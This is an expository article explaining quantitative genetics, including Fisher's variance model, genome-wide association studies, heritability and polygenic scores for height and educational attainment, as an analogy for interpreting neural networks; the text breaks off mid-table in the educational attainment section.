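# Polygenic and omnigenic models of complex traits as an analogy for explaining neural networks

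## Genetic association, heritability and the parts of a neural network

Polygenic traits depend on many places in the genome, each of which usually makes a very small contribution. Height is the standard example, and most common diseases are also polygenic. Under the omnigenic model, proposed in 2017, almost any gene active in the relevant tissue can affect such a trait, mostly through its effects on a smaller set of core genes. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have begun to borrow both ideas from human genetics because some networks also appear to reach their answers by adding up many weak, overlapping rules.

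The analogy raises a question that geneticists have faced for longer than neural network researchers have. What counts as an explanation when an outcome is the sum of thousands of small causes? A list of the causes and their sizes may predict the outcome well without explaining how it comes about. Genetics is a good place to study this problem because geneticists had a working theory of such sums decades before they could identify the genes involved.

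### Variants, traits and a dispute about heredity

A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, usually by a single DNA letter, and the alternative versions are its alleles. Everyone inherits one copy of the genome from each parent, so a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of an allele. A trait is a measurable characteristic, such as height or the level of urate in the blood. The effect size of a variant is the average change in the trait associated with one more copy of the allele. Geneticists usually express it in standard deviations. One standard deviation of height is about 7 cm, so an effect size of 0.05 is about 3.5 mm per copy.

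The study of traits like height began with Francis Galton, who compared parents with their grown children in the 1880s. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* recounts his estimate that parents who averaged 9 cm above the population mean would have children about 6 cm above it. Karl Pearson and W. F. R. Weldon built a statistical school, biometry, on correlations of this kind. In 1900, botanists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's paper on peas, which were either round or wrinkled with nothing in between. William Bateson and the other Mendelians believed that discontinuous differences were the raw material of evolution and gave little weight to continuous ones. The biometricians could not see how discrete factors could produce a smooth range of heights. *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics* reports that when Bateson and Weldon clashed in public at Cambridge in 1904, the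 chairman gave up on restoring order.

The apparent contradiction disappears when many genes affect the same trait. If a gene has two equally common alleles and each copy of one of them adds a centimetre to height, people come in three heights, in the proportions 1:2:1. With ten such genes, a person can have from 0 to 20 height-raising copies, which gives 21 possible heights. The middle heights are common, and each extreme occurs in about one in a million people. Some variation from diet and illness blurs the steps into a bell curve. *A century of variance* (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018) traces this idea back to Mendel and notes that two plant geneticists had tested it by 1910.

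The biometricians were not yet persuaded that Mendelian inheritance could account for their correlations between relatives. Pearson had tried a restricted version and found that the predicted correlations were too low. The statistician Udny Yule attributed this to Pearson's assumption of complete dominance, under which one copy of an allele has the same effect as two. Fisher (1918), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, gave a far more general treatment, in which the factors could differ in size, frequency and degree of dominance. He began by defining the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean. The variances due to independent causes add, so each cause has a definite share of the total variance. For example, two independent causes that would separately produce standard deviations of 3 and 4 cm together produce one of 5 cm, because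 9 + 16 = 25.

From this, Fisher derived how much relatives should resemble each other. A parent passes on half of their alleles, so with random mating the correlation between parent and child equals half the share of the variance that comes from additive effects, meaning effects that sum. For a grandparent and grandchild it is a quarter of that share, and for first cousins an eighth. An observed parent–child correlation of 0.45 for height would put the additive share at 90%. The pattern closely matched the biometricians' tables, except for a discrepancy for first cousins that Fisher blamed on poor data.

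One of Fisher's other conclusions has held up less well. Brothers in his data were slightly more alike in height (a correlation of 0.54) than fathers and sons were (0.51). Fisher attributed the difference to dominance and judged it very unlikely that even 5% of the variance in height had non-heritable causes. Charlesworth and Edwards think that the environment siblings share probably accounts for most of the difference, and they give a modern estimate of roughly 80% for the genetic share of the variance. Fisher's components added up to the right total, but he probably attributed one of them to the wrong cause, which is a risk with any explanation that divides a total into components.

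Fisher's scheme becomes the infinitesimal model when there are infinitely many genes, each with a vanishingly small effect. Quantitative geneticists used this model for most of the twentieth century. It requires no knowledge of any particular gene, so they could not use it to determine how many genes there were. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues, 2021) points out that fewer than ten genes can approximate the model's predictions. It quotes two theorists who wrote in 1989 that the number of genes behind most genetic variation might be as low as 5 to 20 or might be 100 or more. Human geneticists of the 1990s expected a handful, and ran hundreds of small studies that could only have detected large effects.

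### How a genome-wide association study works

Genome-wide association studies (GWAS) settled the question. They test millions of genetic variants, one at a time, for association with a trait. The first appeared in 2005 and studied age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease (Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024, *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*). By January 2021 the public GWAS catalogue listed 246,178 associations.

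Researchers first measure the trait in a large sample and read each person's DNA with an array, a chip that typically covers between 200,000 and two million variants. They infer many of the variants in between by comparison with fully sequenced genomes, a step known as imputation. Then, for each variant separately, they fit a straight line:

y = μ + βx + e

Here y is a person's trait value, x is the number of copies of the allele (0, 1 or 2), μ is the intercept, and e covers everything else, including other variants and the environment. The slope β is the effect size. If people with 0, 1 and 2 copies average 170.00, 170.35 and 170.70 cm, the slope is 0.35 cm, or 0.05 standard deviations. This is essentially Fisher's regression from 1918, as Hivert, Wray and Visscher (2021) explain in *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS*. The slope is an average across everyone in the sample, with all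 their genetic differences, so fitting a straight line does not assume that genes act without interacting.

Differences in ancestry can produce misleading associations. A study of chopstick use in a sample of mixed ancestry would flag variants that are more common in East Asia, even though none of them affects how people handle chopsticks. To guard against this, researchers compute the main axes along which the genotypes in their sample differ (the principal components, which largely track ancestry) and include them in the regression. In their study of blood measurements, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues adjusted for 40 such axes, along with age, month of visit and sample dilution, before testing about 16 million variants. The correction is seldom perfect. Comparing siblings is a stricter check, because each child receives one of a parent's two alleles at random.

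Testing common variants across the genome amounts to roughly a million independent tests. Even if no variant had any effect, about 50,000 of those tests would give p < 0.05, so the usual standard of significance is useless here. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives the conventional threshold, p < 5×10⁻⁸. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, arrived at a similar figure, 7.2×10⁻⁸, by repeatedly shuffling real British data. A threshold this strict keeps false positives rare, but many real effects fall short of it in any given sample.

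Usually a whole group of neighbouring variants crosses the significance threshold together. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so the alleles at nearby variants tend to be inherited together. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium and measure it by r², which runs from 0 to 1. A variant with no effect on the trait will show an association if it lies close to one that has an effect. Broekema, Bakker and Jonkers (2020), in *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization*, give distances of up to 500,000 DNA letters between strongly linked variants, and more than 95% of such variants lie outside genes, where their function is hard to determine.

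Linkage disequilibrium helps discovery because an array can detect a causal variant that it does not contain. If r² between that variant and one on the array is 0.8, the sample needs to be only 1.25 times as large. But linkage also makes it harder to identify which variant is causal. The evidence that separates a causal variant from its linked neighbour grows in proportion to n(1 − r²), where n is the sample size, according to *10 Years of GWAS Discovery* (Visscher, Wray and colleagues, 2017). At r² = 0.95, telling the two apart takes about twenty times as many people as finding the signal did. At r² = 1, no sample from that population is large enough, and geneticists have to turn to laboratory experiments or to populations with a different pattern of linkage.

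### Heritability and the polygenic score

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a given population that goes with genetic differences. Because it concerns differences between people, a heritability of 80% for height does not mean that genes supplied 136 of somebody's 170 cm. Genes give humans five fingers on each hand, but if most departures from five come from accidents, the heritability of finger number is low. Better food for the worst-fed children in a country would raise the heritability of height there without changing any genes. Fisher warned on his first page against loose talk of a "percentage of causation" because it hides the distinction between the individual and the population.

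The classical way to estimate heritability is from how closely relatives resemble each other. This is simplest when genetic effects add, relatives have no other reason to be alike, and mating is random, as *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating* explains. Humans violate at least the last condition. In the data Fisher used, the heights of husbands and wives had a correlation of 0.28. A newer method tests whether, among people who are not closely related, those who happen to share slightly more of their common variants are also slightly more alike. The result is called SNP-based heritability, where SNP stands for "single-nucleotide polymorphism", a one-letter variant. It leaves out any genetic effects that the measured variants do not track.

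A polygenic score turns GWAS results into a prediction for one person. It is a weighted sum,

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

in which each x is the person's count of an allele and each β is the effect size from an earlier study. Here is the calculation for two people and three invented variants, with effects in standard deviations.

| Variant | Effect per copy | Person A: copies | Person A: contribution | Person B: copies | Person B: contribution |
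|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | 2 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 1 | −0.03 | 2 | −0.06 |
| 3 | +0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.02 |
| Score | | | **+0.07** | | **−0.04** |

The gap of 0.11 standard deviations would be about 8 mm of height. Real scores use from a few dozen to more than a million variants, with a correction to avoid counting the same signal twice when variants are linked. The calculation uses no information about what a variant does. Person A's score would be the same if variant 1 acted in bone, acted in the brain, or did nothing and was just located near the variant that affected height.

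### The arithmetic of small effects

How much does one variant explain? If an allele has frequency p in the population, a person's count of it is the result of two independent draws, and the variance of that count is 2p(1 − p). Multiplying the count by β multiplies the variance by β². With the trait measured in standard deviations, its total variance is 1, so the share that the variant explains is

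2p(1 − p)β²

For p = 0.3 and β = 0.05 this gives 0.42 × 0.0025 = 0.00105, or about 0.1%.

The share of variance a variant explains also determines how many people a study needs to detect it. The significance threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ corresponds to an estimate 5.45 standard errors from zero, and 5.45² is 29.7. On that squared scale, the expected signal is roughly the sample size times the share of variance explained. For a variant that explains 0.105% of the variance, a study therefore needs about 29.7 / 0.00105, or 28,000 people, to have an even chance of detecting it. For a variant with β = 0.01, an effect one fifth as large, the share falls to 0.0042% and the required sample is twenty-five times larger, about 700,000. Researchers normally plan for an 80% chance of detection, which requires about 38,000 people for the first variant and 940,000 for the second.

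The share of variation a genetic variant explains depends on its frequency as well as its effect. Visscher and colleagues mention rare variants that shift height by up to 2 cm per copy but each explain about as much of the variation as common variants that shift it by around a millimetre. A variant can therefore matter a lot to the few people who carry it and explain very little of the variance in the population.

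If a trait depends on 10,000 independent variants of the weaker kind, each with p = 0.3 and β = 0.01, together they explain 42% of the variance. A study of 100,000 people would, on average, detect about three of them. Results like this led geneticists to use the term "missing heritability" for the gap between the heritability estimated from relatives and the share explained by identified variants.

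### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers, such as the pixels of a picture or a coded piece of text, into another. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces any negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With that function, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 turns inputs of 3 and 1 into a total of 0.5, which is also its activation. Inputs of 1 and 1 give a total of −0.5, so the activation is zero. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large network has billions, until the outputs are mostly right.

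Neurons come in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier ones as input. The network's final output is a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A standard formula converts logits into probabilities. If "cat" has a logit of 3 and "dog" a logit of 1, the odds are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of "cat". Contributions that add to a logit therefore multiply the odds. Geneticists often use the same logarithmic scale to study diseases that people either have or do not have.

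In most networks, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations that reach the final layer, so it has the same form as a polygenic score. But a person's allele counts are fixed at conception, while the earlier layers compute the activations, and in those layers the effect of one input can depend on another. In the neuron above, raising the first input from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 when the second is 0 and changes nothing when the second is 1. The network also carries out the final sum as a step in its computation, whereas no cell computes a polygenic score, which analysts construct from regression slopes.

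A component is whatever part of the network a researcher chooses to study, such as a neuron, an attention head (a unit in language models that moves information from one position in the text to another) or a filter (a small pattern detector that an image network applies across the whole picture). To find out what a component contributes, researchers use ablation, which means replacing its activation and measuring how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on another input. The choice of replacement affects the result, since the later layers may never receive a zero from that component in normal use. Ablation can also miss a component's contribution entirely if another component can make up for its loss.

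A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers think carries out a particular task. They usually test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring the share of the network's performance that remains, called faithfulness. If the whole network answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and the circuit alone answers 81, the faithfulness is 90%. A heuristic is a simple rule, learned in training, that responds to a pattern in the input and favours certain outputs. A network that sorts film reviews might have one heuristic for the word "dull" and another for a string of exclamation marks, each of which changes the logit for "favourable" a little and is often wrong by itself.

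With these terms in place, the genetic vocabulary has some candidate counterparts.

| In genetics | Possible counterpart in a neural network |
|---|---|
| Variant | Component, either intact or ablated |
| Trait | Output, usually a logit or a difference between two logits |
| Effect size | Average change in the output when the component is ablated |
| Population | A set of inputs, or a set of ablations |

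The last row fits awkwardly because effect sizes, heritability and variance explained all presuppose a population of people whose genomes differ, whereas a trained network is a single object with a single set of weights. The researcher therefore has to supply the variation, for example by running many inputs through the unchanged network, or by running the same input through many versions of it, each with different components ablated. The counterpart of the population is the set of inputs in the first case and the set of ablated networks in the second, so averages over the two measure different things.

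## Height: thousands of variants and the missing heritability

Height is easy to measure and highly heritable, and geneticists have found more common variants associated with it than with any other human trait. That makes it the best case for judging how much a nearly complete list of small genetic causes can explain.

### From one gene to 12,111 variants

The first GWAS of height covered nearly 5,000 people and found an association near a single gene, *HMGA2*, according to *The role of height-associated loci identified in genome wide association studies*. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that three early studies, with more than 50,000 samples combined, then brought the total to 54 loci (stretches of the genome that each contain one or more associated variants). Together, these loci explained about 5% of the variance in height. In 2010 the international GIANT consortium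 raised the sample to 183,727 people and the number of loci to 180. *Novel Modulators of the Growth Hormone* reports that these 180 loci explained about 10% of the variance.

In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, the largest of these studies, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) combined data from 281 studies with 5.4 million participants. They found 12,111 variants with nearly independent associations, meaning that each one adds to the prediction after accounting for its neighbours. They also re-analysed three earlier GWAS and parts of their own data with a single method to see how the number of variants found depends on sample size. Their counts for the earlier studies differ somewhat from the published ones. The second column gives the largest number of people tested for any one variant.

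| Data | People | Associated variants | Share of the genome close to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 GWAS | 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 2014 GWAS | 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 2018 GWAS | 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 2022, European ancestry, first part | 1,632,839 | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2022, European ancestry, second part | 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 2022, all of European ancestry | 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |
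| 2022, all ancestries | 5,314,291 | 12,111 | 21.6% |

The number of variants found grew almost in proportion to the sample, but the later ones had smaller effects and explained less of the variance in height. When the sample of people of European ancestry grew from 2.5 million to 4.1 million, the number of variants rose by 40%, while the variance a polygenic score could explain rose by less than 2.7 percentage points.

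Yengo and colleagues tested their scores on people who were not in the GWAS. Among those of European ancestry, a score built from the 12,111 variants explained 40% of the variance in height, and one built from about 1.1 million common variants explained 45%. If the standard deviation of height is 7 cm, a score that explains 40% leaves a standard deviation of about 5.4 cm around each prediction (7 × √0.6). The average height of a person's two parents explained 44%. Parental average and score together explained 55%, because they contain partly different information. The score also explained about a third of the variance between siblings, for whom the parental average gives identical predictions.

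Yengo and colleagues use "saturated" mainly to mean that they have located the regions where common variants affect height. They drew a window of 35,000 DNA letters on either side of each associated variant and merged overlapping windows, producing 7,209 regions that cover about a fifth of the genome. They then estimated how much of the variance in height was associated with common variants inside and outside these regions. In people of European ancestry, the regions contained essentially all of the SNP-based heritability. Regions drawn the same way around randomly chosen variants of similar frequency and linkage contained only 27% of it. Further GWAS of common variants should therefore find more variants within the known regions but few new regions.

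This completeness is fairly coarse, because a region averages about 90,000 letters in length and can contain many causal variants. Near *ACAN*, a gene in which mutations cause short stature and skeletal disorders, 25 independent associations lie within 100,000 letters of one another. Completeness also took more data than expected. Geneticists had predicted that just over 3 million people would be enough to find 6,000 to 7,000 variants accounting for more than 90% of SNP-based heritability, but it took about 10,000 variants to account for 80–90%. If the forecasts for other traits are too low by a similar margin, a GWAS of body-mass index would need about 50 million people to reach the same level of completeness.

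The 40% figure applies only to people of European ancestry, who made up three quarters of the sample. In the other ancestry groups, the same variants explained about 10% to 20% of the variance, and the least in people of African ancestry. The variants had similar effects across groups, and Yengo and colleagues attribute most of the drop in variance explained to differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency.

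### The missing heritability

In 2009, when only about 40 loci were known, explaining height by adding up variants looked much less promising. Manolio, Collins and colleagues (2009) noted in *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* that those loci explained 5% of the variance in height, while heritability was about 80%. Most diseases showed a similar gap. The 18 loci known for type 2 diabetes accounted for 6% of its heritability. Age-related macular degeneration was an exception, since five loci accounted for half of its heritability.

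Manolio and colleagues reviewed several explanations. Many more variants might have effects too small for existing samples to detect. Rare variants with larger effects might also contribute, but the arrays of the time concentrated on common ones. The arrays were also poor at detecting structural variants, such as deletions and duplications of long stretches of DNA. Interactions between genes might explain some of the gap. Finally, relatives might resemble each other partly because they share an environment, in which case the estimate of 80% was too high and less heritability was missing than it seemed.

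For height, they already had some evidence against the last explanation. Full siblings share half of their DNA on average, but the exact share varies by chance. In one large study it ranged from 37% to 62%. If genes affect height, pairs who share more DNA should be closer in height. Siblings usually grow up in the same home regardless of how much DNA they share, so this comparison largely removes the effect of a shared environment. The comparison also gave a heritability of 0.8.

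### How to estimate a sum without knowing its terms

Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, tested the first explanation without a larger GWAS. They estimated how much of the variance in height 294,831 common variants jointly explained in 3,925 Australians of European descent, without trying to identify individual variants. They excluded relatives so that no two people in the sample were more closely related than roughly cousins two to three times removed.

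The first step is to calculate how similar each pair of people is across all the variants. For persons j and k, the genetic relationship is

Aⱼₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − 2pᵢ)(xᵢₖ − 2pᵢ) / 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where xᵢⱼ is person j's count of an allele at variant i, pᵢ is the frequency of that allele, and N is the number of variants. The average count is 2pᵢ, so a variant raises the total when both people are above average or both are below, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. Take an allele with a frequency of 0.3, for which the average count is 0.6 and the variance is 0.42. Two people with two copies each contribute 1.4 × 1.4 / 0.42, or about 4.7. A person with two copies and a person with none contribute 1.4 × (−0.6) / 0.42, or −2. Over hundreds of thousands of variants these contributions nearly cancel, and the relationships in the sample all lay between about −0.025 and 0.025.

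The second step is to compare these small differences in relationship with differences in height. Yang and colleagues treated each person's height as the sum of a genetic part, made up of many small random effects, and a remainder. If V is the total variance of height and G is the variance due to the genetic part, the expected squared difference in height between two people is

2V − 2GAⱼₖ

A graph of squared height differences against relationships should therefore be a downward-sloping straight line whose slope gives G. Across the roughly 7.7 million pairs in the sample, the line had an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01. Halving the sizes of these figures gives V = 0.99 and G = 0.505, so the variants explained 51% of the variance. For their main result, Yang and colleagues used a more precise method, restricted maximum likelihood, which finds the variances that make the observed heights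 most probable. It gave 45%, with a standard error of 8 points.

The signal in any one pair is tiny. On the fitted line, two people with a relationship of 0.02 have an expected squared difference of 1.96, compared with 2.00 for two people with a relationship of −0.02. The estimate therefore depends on millions of pairs, and it provides no information about which variants are responsible.

Common variants thus explained about nine times as much as the loci that geneticists had identified by then. Most of the heritability had gone undetected because the individual effects were too small to reach significance. Yang and colleagues attributed the remaining gap, between 45% and 80%, to imperfect linkage between the variants on the array and the causal ones. To estimate how much this linkage problem lowered their figure, they divided the variants into two groups and checked how well relationships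 calculated from one group predicted those in the other. The corrected estimate was 54% if causal variants resembled the ones on the array, and 84%, with a standard error of 16 points, if the rarer allele of every causal variant had a frequency below 10%. Imperfect linkage could therefore account for the whole gap, but the analysis did not establish that it did.

Differences in ancestry can distort the results of this method, as they can those of a GWAS, but the estimate changed little when Yang and colleagues adjusted for up to ten axes of European ancestry. They also found that pairs of people who were genetically more alike on one chromosome were no more alike on the others. If distant family ties or ancestry had produced the result, those pairs would have been more alike on other chromosomes too. In a larger sample of 11,586 people, Yang (2011) again obtained about 45% for height, and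 the variance that each chromosome explained was proportional to its length, as one would expect if a very large number of variants across the genome affect height.

The strongest confirmation came in 2022, when the best polygenic score from Yengo and colleagues explained 45% of the variance in height. Yang and colleagues had estimated the same percentage twelve years earlier from fewer than 4,000 people, when almost none of the variants contributing to it were known.

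### Whole genomes and the remaining gap

The array data did not show how much rare variants contribute. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, studied this using whole-genome sequences from 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers. They extended the 2010 method to 40 million variants, including alleles as rare as one in 10,000, and calculated people's genetic relatedness separately for variants of different frequencies.

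The variants explained 70.9% of the variance in height, with a standard error of 0.6 points. This agrees with an earlier sequencing study of only about 25,000 people, *Assessing the contribution of rare variants to complex trait heritability* (Wainschtein, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which estimated 68% with a standard error of 10 points.

Wainschtein and colleagues also estimated heritability in the traditional way, from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. Averaged over 34 traits and diseases, the sequenced variants accounted for 88% of that heritability, with 68 points from common variants and 20 from rare ones. For 15 traits, the two estimates did not differ significantly even though both were fairly precise, so the heritability of those traits may no longer be missing. Height is not one of the 15, since the relatives gave a heritability of 88.2% and the sequenced variants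 leave 17 points of that, about a fifth, unexplained.

Part of the remainder could come from even rarer variants, from long structural variants that the sequencing method reads poorly, or from the 8% of the genome absent from the study's reference sequence. Wainschtein and colleagues roughly checked two of these possibilities. Adding the rarest variants changed the estimates by about 6% in either direction, averaged across traits, though they warn that the method is unreliable for these variants. Common variants in the absent part of the genome appeared to add less than 5% to common-variant heritability. Neither contribution looks large enough to close the gap for height.

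The other possibility is that the estimate from relatives is too high. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a blog post on these results, argues that such estimates include an unknown amount of resemblance due to the environment. Tall people also tend to have children with tall people, which further complicates the estimates for height. Wainschtein and colleagues corrected for this. In a second method of analysing the sequence data, the correction lowered the estimate from 86% to 70%, a difference almost as large as the gap itself. The gap would be only about nine points if measured against the 80% estimate from comparing siblings. Geneticists have therefore found most of the missing heritability of height, and the size of what remains depends partly on how they estimate the total.

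### What the top of the list means

Thousands of loci are too many to study one by one in the laboratory, so researchers tend to begin with the most significant. Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, examined what such a ranking measures by comparing GWAS with burden tests for 209 traits in the UK Biobank. A burden test pools the rare variants that disable a gene and compares people who carry one with people who do not. It points directly to a gene, whereas most GWAS hits lie outside genes.

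Most of the 1,852 genes supported by burden tests lay within a GWAS locus, but the two methods ranked them very differently. For each trait, Spence and colleagues worked down the list of GWAS loci until they had picked as many genes as the burden test had found (82 for height). Only 480 of the 1,852 genes (26%) were in these top loci, even though the procedure made overlap more likely: the loci were wide, and the researchers chose a gene with burden support whenever a locus contained one.

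Two genes illustrate the disagreement between the burden tests and the GWAS. *NPR2* is the second most significant gene in the burden tests, and mutations in it cause short stature in humans and mice, but its locus ranks 243rd in the GWAS. The locus that contains *HHIP* ranks third in the GWAS, with many separate signals and p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁵. *HHIP* is a plausible gene for height because its protein binds to Hedgehog proteins, which help to lay out the body and form the limbs. Yet neither *HHIP* nor any other gene in the locus shows more than a trace of a signal in the burden tests.

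Spence and colleagues distinguish two properties that might make a gene worth a high rank. They define trait importance as the square of its effect on the trait, γ₁², where γ₁ is the average change in the trait when a variant disables the gene. Trait specificity is that importance as a share of the gene's importance for all traits that affect survival and reproduction, measured on a suitable scale:

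γ₁² / (γ₁² + γ₂² + γ₃² + …)

The same definitions apply to single variants, with the variant's own effects in place of γ.

Suppose that disabling gene A changes height by 0.3 units and one other trait by 0.1. Its importance for height is 0.09, and its specificity is 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%. Disabling gene B changes height and five other traits by 0.6 units each. Its importance for height is 0.36, four times that of gene A, but its specificity is one sixth, or 17%.

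A burden test should rank gene A higher. The expected signal is proportional to γ₁²p(1 − p), where p is the combined frequency of the disabling variants, just as the variance explained by a single variant depends on its frequency. Natural selection keeps these variants rare, and the more harm they do, the rarer they are. If selection favours intermediate values of most traits, the harm is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared effects on all of them. The frequency term is then proportional to 1 / (γ₁² + γ₂² + …), and multiplying it by γ₁² gives the specificity. A gene's importance alone therefore doesn't affect the expected signal. If all of its effects were twice as large, each carrier would provide four times the signal, but there would be a quarter as many carriers. With equal mutation rates, gene A's signal in the example would be more than five times as strong as gene B's, despite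 gene A's smaller effect on height.

The same reasoning applies to GWAS, except that GWAS ranks variants instead of genes. A variant outside a gene may change the gene's activity in only one tissue or at one stage of development, so it can be specific to height even when the gene affects many traits. Spence and colleagues suggest that such variants account for the many GWAS loci with almost no burden signal, which would fit the pattern at *HHIP*.

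Gene length affects the burden ranking because a longer gene has more places where a mutation can disable it. All else equal, a gene with twice as many such places has about twice as many carriers and twice the expected signal. Longer genes did not have noticeably larger effects in the data, but researchers could estimate those effects more precisely, so long genes were significant for more traits and appeared more pleiotropic than they were.

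Chance affects the GWAS ranking more than the burden-test ranking. Allele frequencies drift because some people happen to leave more children than others. The variance a variant explains is proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the allele's frequency. This quantity is 0.5 for an allele at 50% and 0.095 for an allele at 5%, so two variants with the same effects can differ fivefold in signal because one happened to become common. Drift affects burden tests less because they average over many variants in each gene.

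The link between rank and specificity rests on a model of how selection acts. Nobody can measure specificity directly, because that would require knowing a gene's true effects on every relevant trait, so Spence and colleagues tested the prediction indirectly. For nine traits that they could assign to one tissue or cell type, genes active mainly there gave stronger burden signals, as the model predicts. They also found that the total heritability from all the variants that act on a gene was a better guide to its importance than the rank of individual hits. The total rose more closely with the strength of selection on the gene, which they used as a stand-in for importance.

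### From the list to a growing body

Geneticists have established that height depends on many thousands of variants, where in the genome the common ones lie, and how much of the variance they explain together, all without any account of mechanism. These results are also robust. The effect sizes that Yengo and colleagues estimated had a correlation of 0.93 with those in 49,160 Estonians. Wainschtein and colleagues found rare variants for height, and 97% of them lay within 100,000 letters of a locus already known for the trait.

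Yengo and colleagues also found that samples of about 250,000 people were enough to identify the broad groups of genes involved. Associated variants cluster near the 462 genes in which mutations are known to cause disorders of skeletal growth. But up to 31% of the variants lie more than 50,000 DNA letters from any gene, and Yengo and colleagues describe the step from variant to gene and mechanism as "a key bottleneck". Better statistical methods can help with the first part of that step. For example, Depope (2026) presents an algorithm that picks out the right variants in whole-genome data more accurately than existing methods.

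Even a perfect list of causal variants would not explain how someone grows to 185 cm. Two people can have the same polygenic score with largely different sets of alleles. For *HHIP*, biologists know which proteins its protein binds to and that those proteins help form the limbs. The GWAS links variants near the gene to differences in adult height, but it does not show how each variant changes the activity of *HHIP*, at what age the change matters, or how it makes a bone a fraction of a millimetre longer.

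## Educational attainment: prediction from a score without a mechanism

Geneticists can look for the mechanisms behind height in the growing skeleton, but they have no equivalent place to look for those behind educational attainment, the number of years a person spends in school. Attainment depends on ability and temperament, but also on school-leaving laws, tuition fees and parents' expectations. Geneticists have still studied it in some of their largest samples, because medical studies routinely ask participants how long they stayed in school.

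### Three million people

*Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a GWAS of 3,037,499 people of European ancestry, three quarters of them 23andMe research participants. The study found 3,952 nearly independent variants associated with educational attainment, compared with 1,271 in the previous study of 1.1 million people. For the median variant, one more copy of the allele is associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling, and 90% of the effects lie between 0.9 and 3.5 weeks.

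In two American samples that had not been part of the GWAS, the resulting polygenic score explained 15.8% of the variance in schooling among people followed from adolescence into adulthood and 12.0% among people over 50. A score limited to the significant variants explained only 9.1% and 7.0%, so variants too weak to detect individually contribute much of the predictive power.

In the younger sample, 7% of the people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 71% in the highest tenth. This contrast makes the score look more informative about individuals than it is. The score explains 15.8% of the variance, which reduces the standard deviation of prediction errors by only about 8%. Okbay and colleagues conclude that the score cannot meaningfully predict how far any one person will go in school.

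The biological results are more limited. The association signals are stronger around genes highly active in neurons than around genes highly active in glia, the brain's supporting cells. This suggests that the brain is involved, but it doesn't explain how any particular variant adds a week and a half of schooling. The score is also not specific to education, since it predicted all ten common diseases that Okbay and colleagues examined, on average about half as well as scores built for those diseases.

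### Predicting for the wrong reason

The weights in the score come from comparing people in different families, who differ in many ways besides their genes. So the score can reflect three things other than the effect of a person's own alleles.

One is population structure, the problem behind the chopsticks example. An allele that is more common in a region with better schools tends to get a positive weight even if it has no effect on education. After adjusting for the main axes of ancestry, Okbay and colleagues still attributed 7% of the inflation in their test statistics to confounding.

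Parents' genes can also affect a child through the home. A parent passes on only half of their alleles, but all of them can influence the parent's own education, income and behaviour. Because a child's score resembles the parents' scores, it partly predicts the kind of home the child grew up in. *Genetic link between family socioeconomic status and children's educational achievement* (Krapohl and Plomin, 2015) found evidence of this in 3,000 unrelated British children. A score from an earlier GWAS explained about 3.0% of the variance in the children's exam results at 16 and about 2.5% of the variance in their families' socioeconomic status. Children's genes can hardly have determined their parents' schooling or jobs, so the 2.5% must reflect something parents and children share.

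Mate choice also inflates the score's predictive power. If people with more schooling tend to have children together, a child who inherits an allele that raises schooling from one parent is more likely to inherit other such alleles from the second parent. Under random mating, alleles on different chromosomes would be uncorrelated, but here they become correlated, so the estimated effect of each variant includes part of the effects of the others.

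Okbay and colleagues measured this sorting in about 2,300 British couples. Partners' years of schooling had a correlation of 0.43. If people chose partners on schooling alone, the correlation between partners' scores should be 0.031, which is 0.43 multiplied by each partner's correlation between schooling and score. The observed correlation was 0.175, more than five times as large. For height, the same calculation predicted 0.087, and the observed value of 0.106 matched it within the margin of error.

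Partners must therefore also match on something else correlated with the education score. Adjusting for schooling and for 40 axes of ancestry still left a correlation of 0.091 between partners' scores. In the Scottish part of the sample, adjusting further for cognitive performance and vocabulary lowered the correlation only from 0.113 to 0.083. Okbay and colleagues suggest personality, social class and where people lived when they met as possible reasons for the remaining correlation. Whatever the reasons are, they probably also contribute to the score's predictive power.

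### What a comparison of siblings removes

Because chance decides which of their parents' alleles siblings receive, differences between siblings' scores are unrelated to the family's ancestry, neighbourhood or income.

Suppose that a child gets 14 years of schooling if the child's own score and the parents' average score are both zero. Each point of the child's score adds 0.5 years, and each point of the parents' average adds 0.8 years, through the home or anything else that goes with the parents' scores. Here are two families with two children each.

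| Family | Parents' average score | Child's score | Years of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | 14 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 15.8 |
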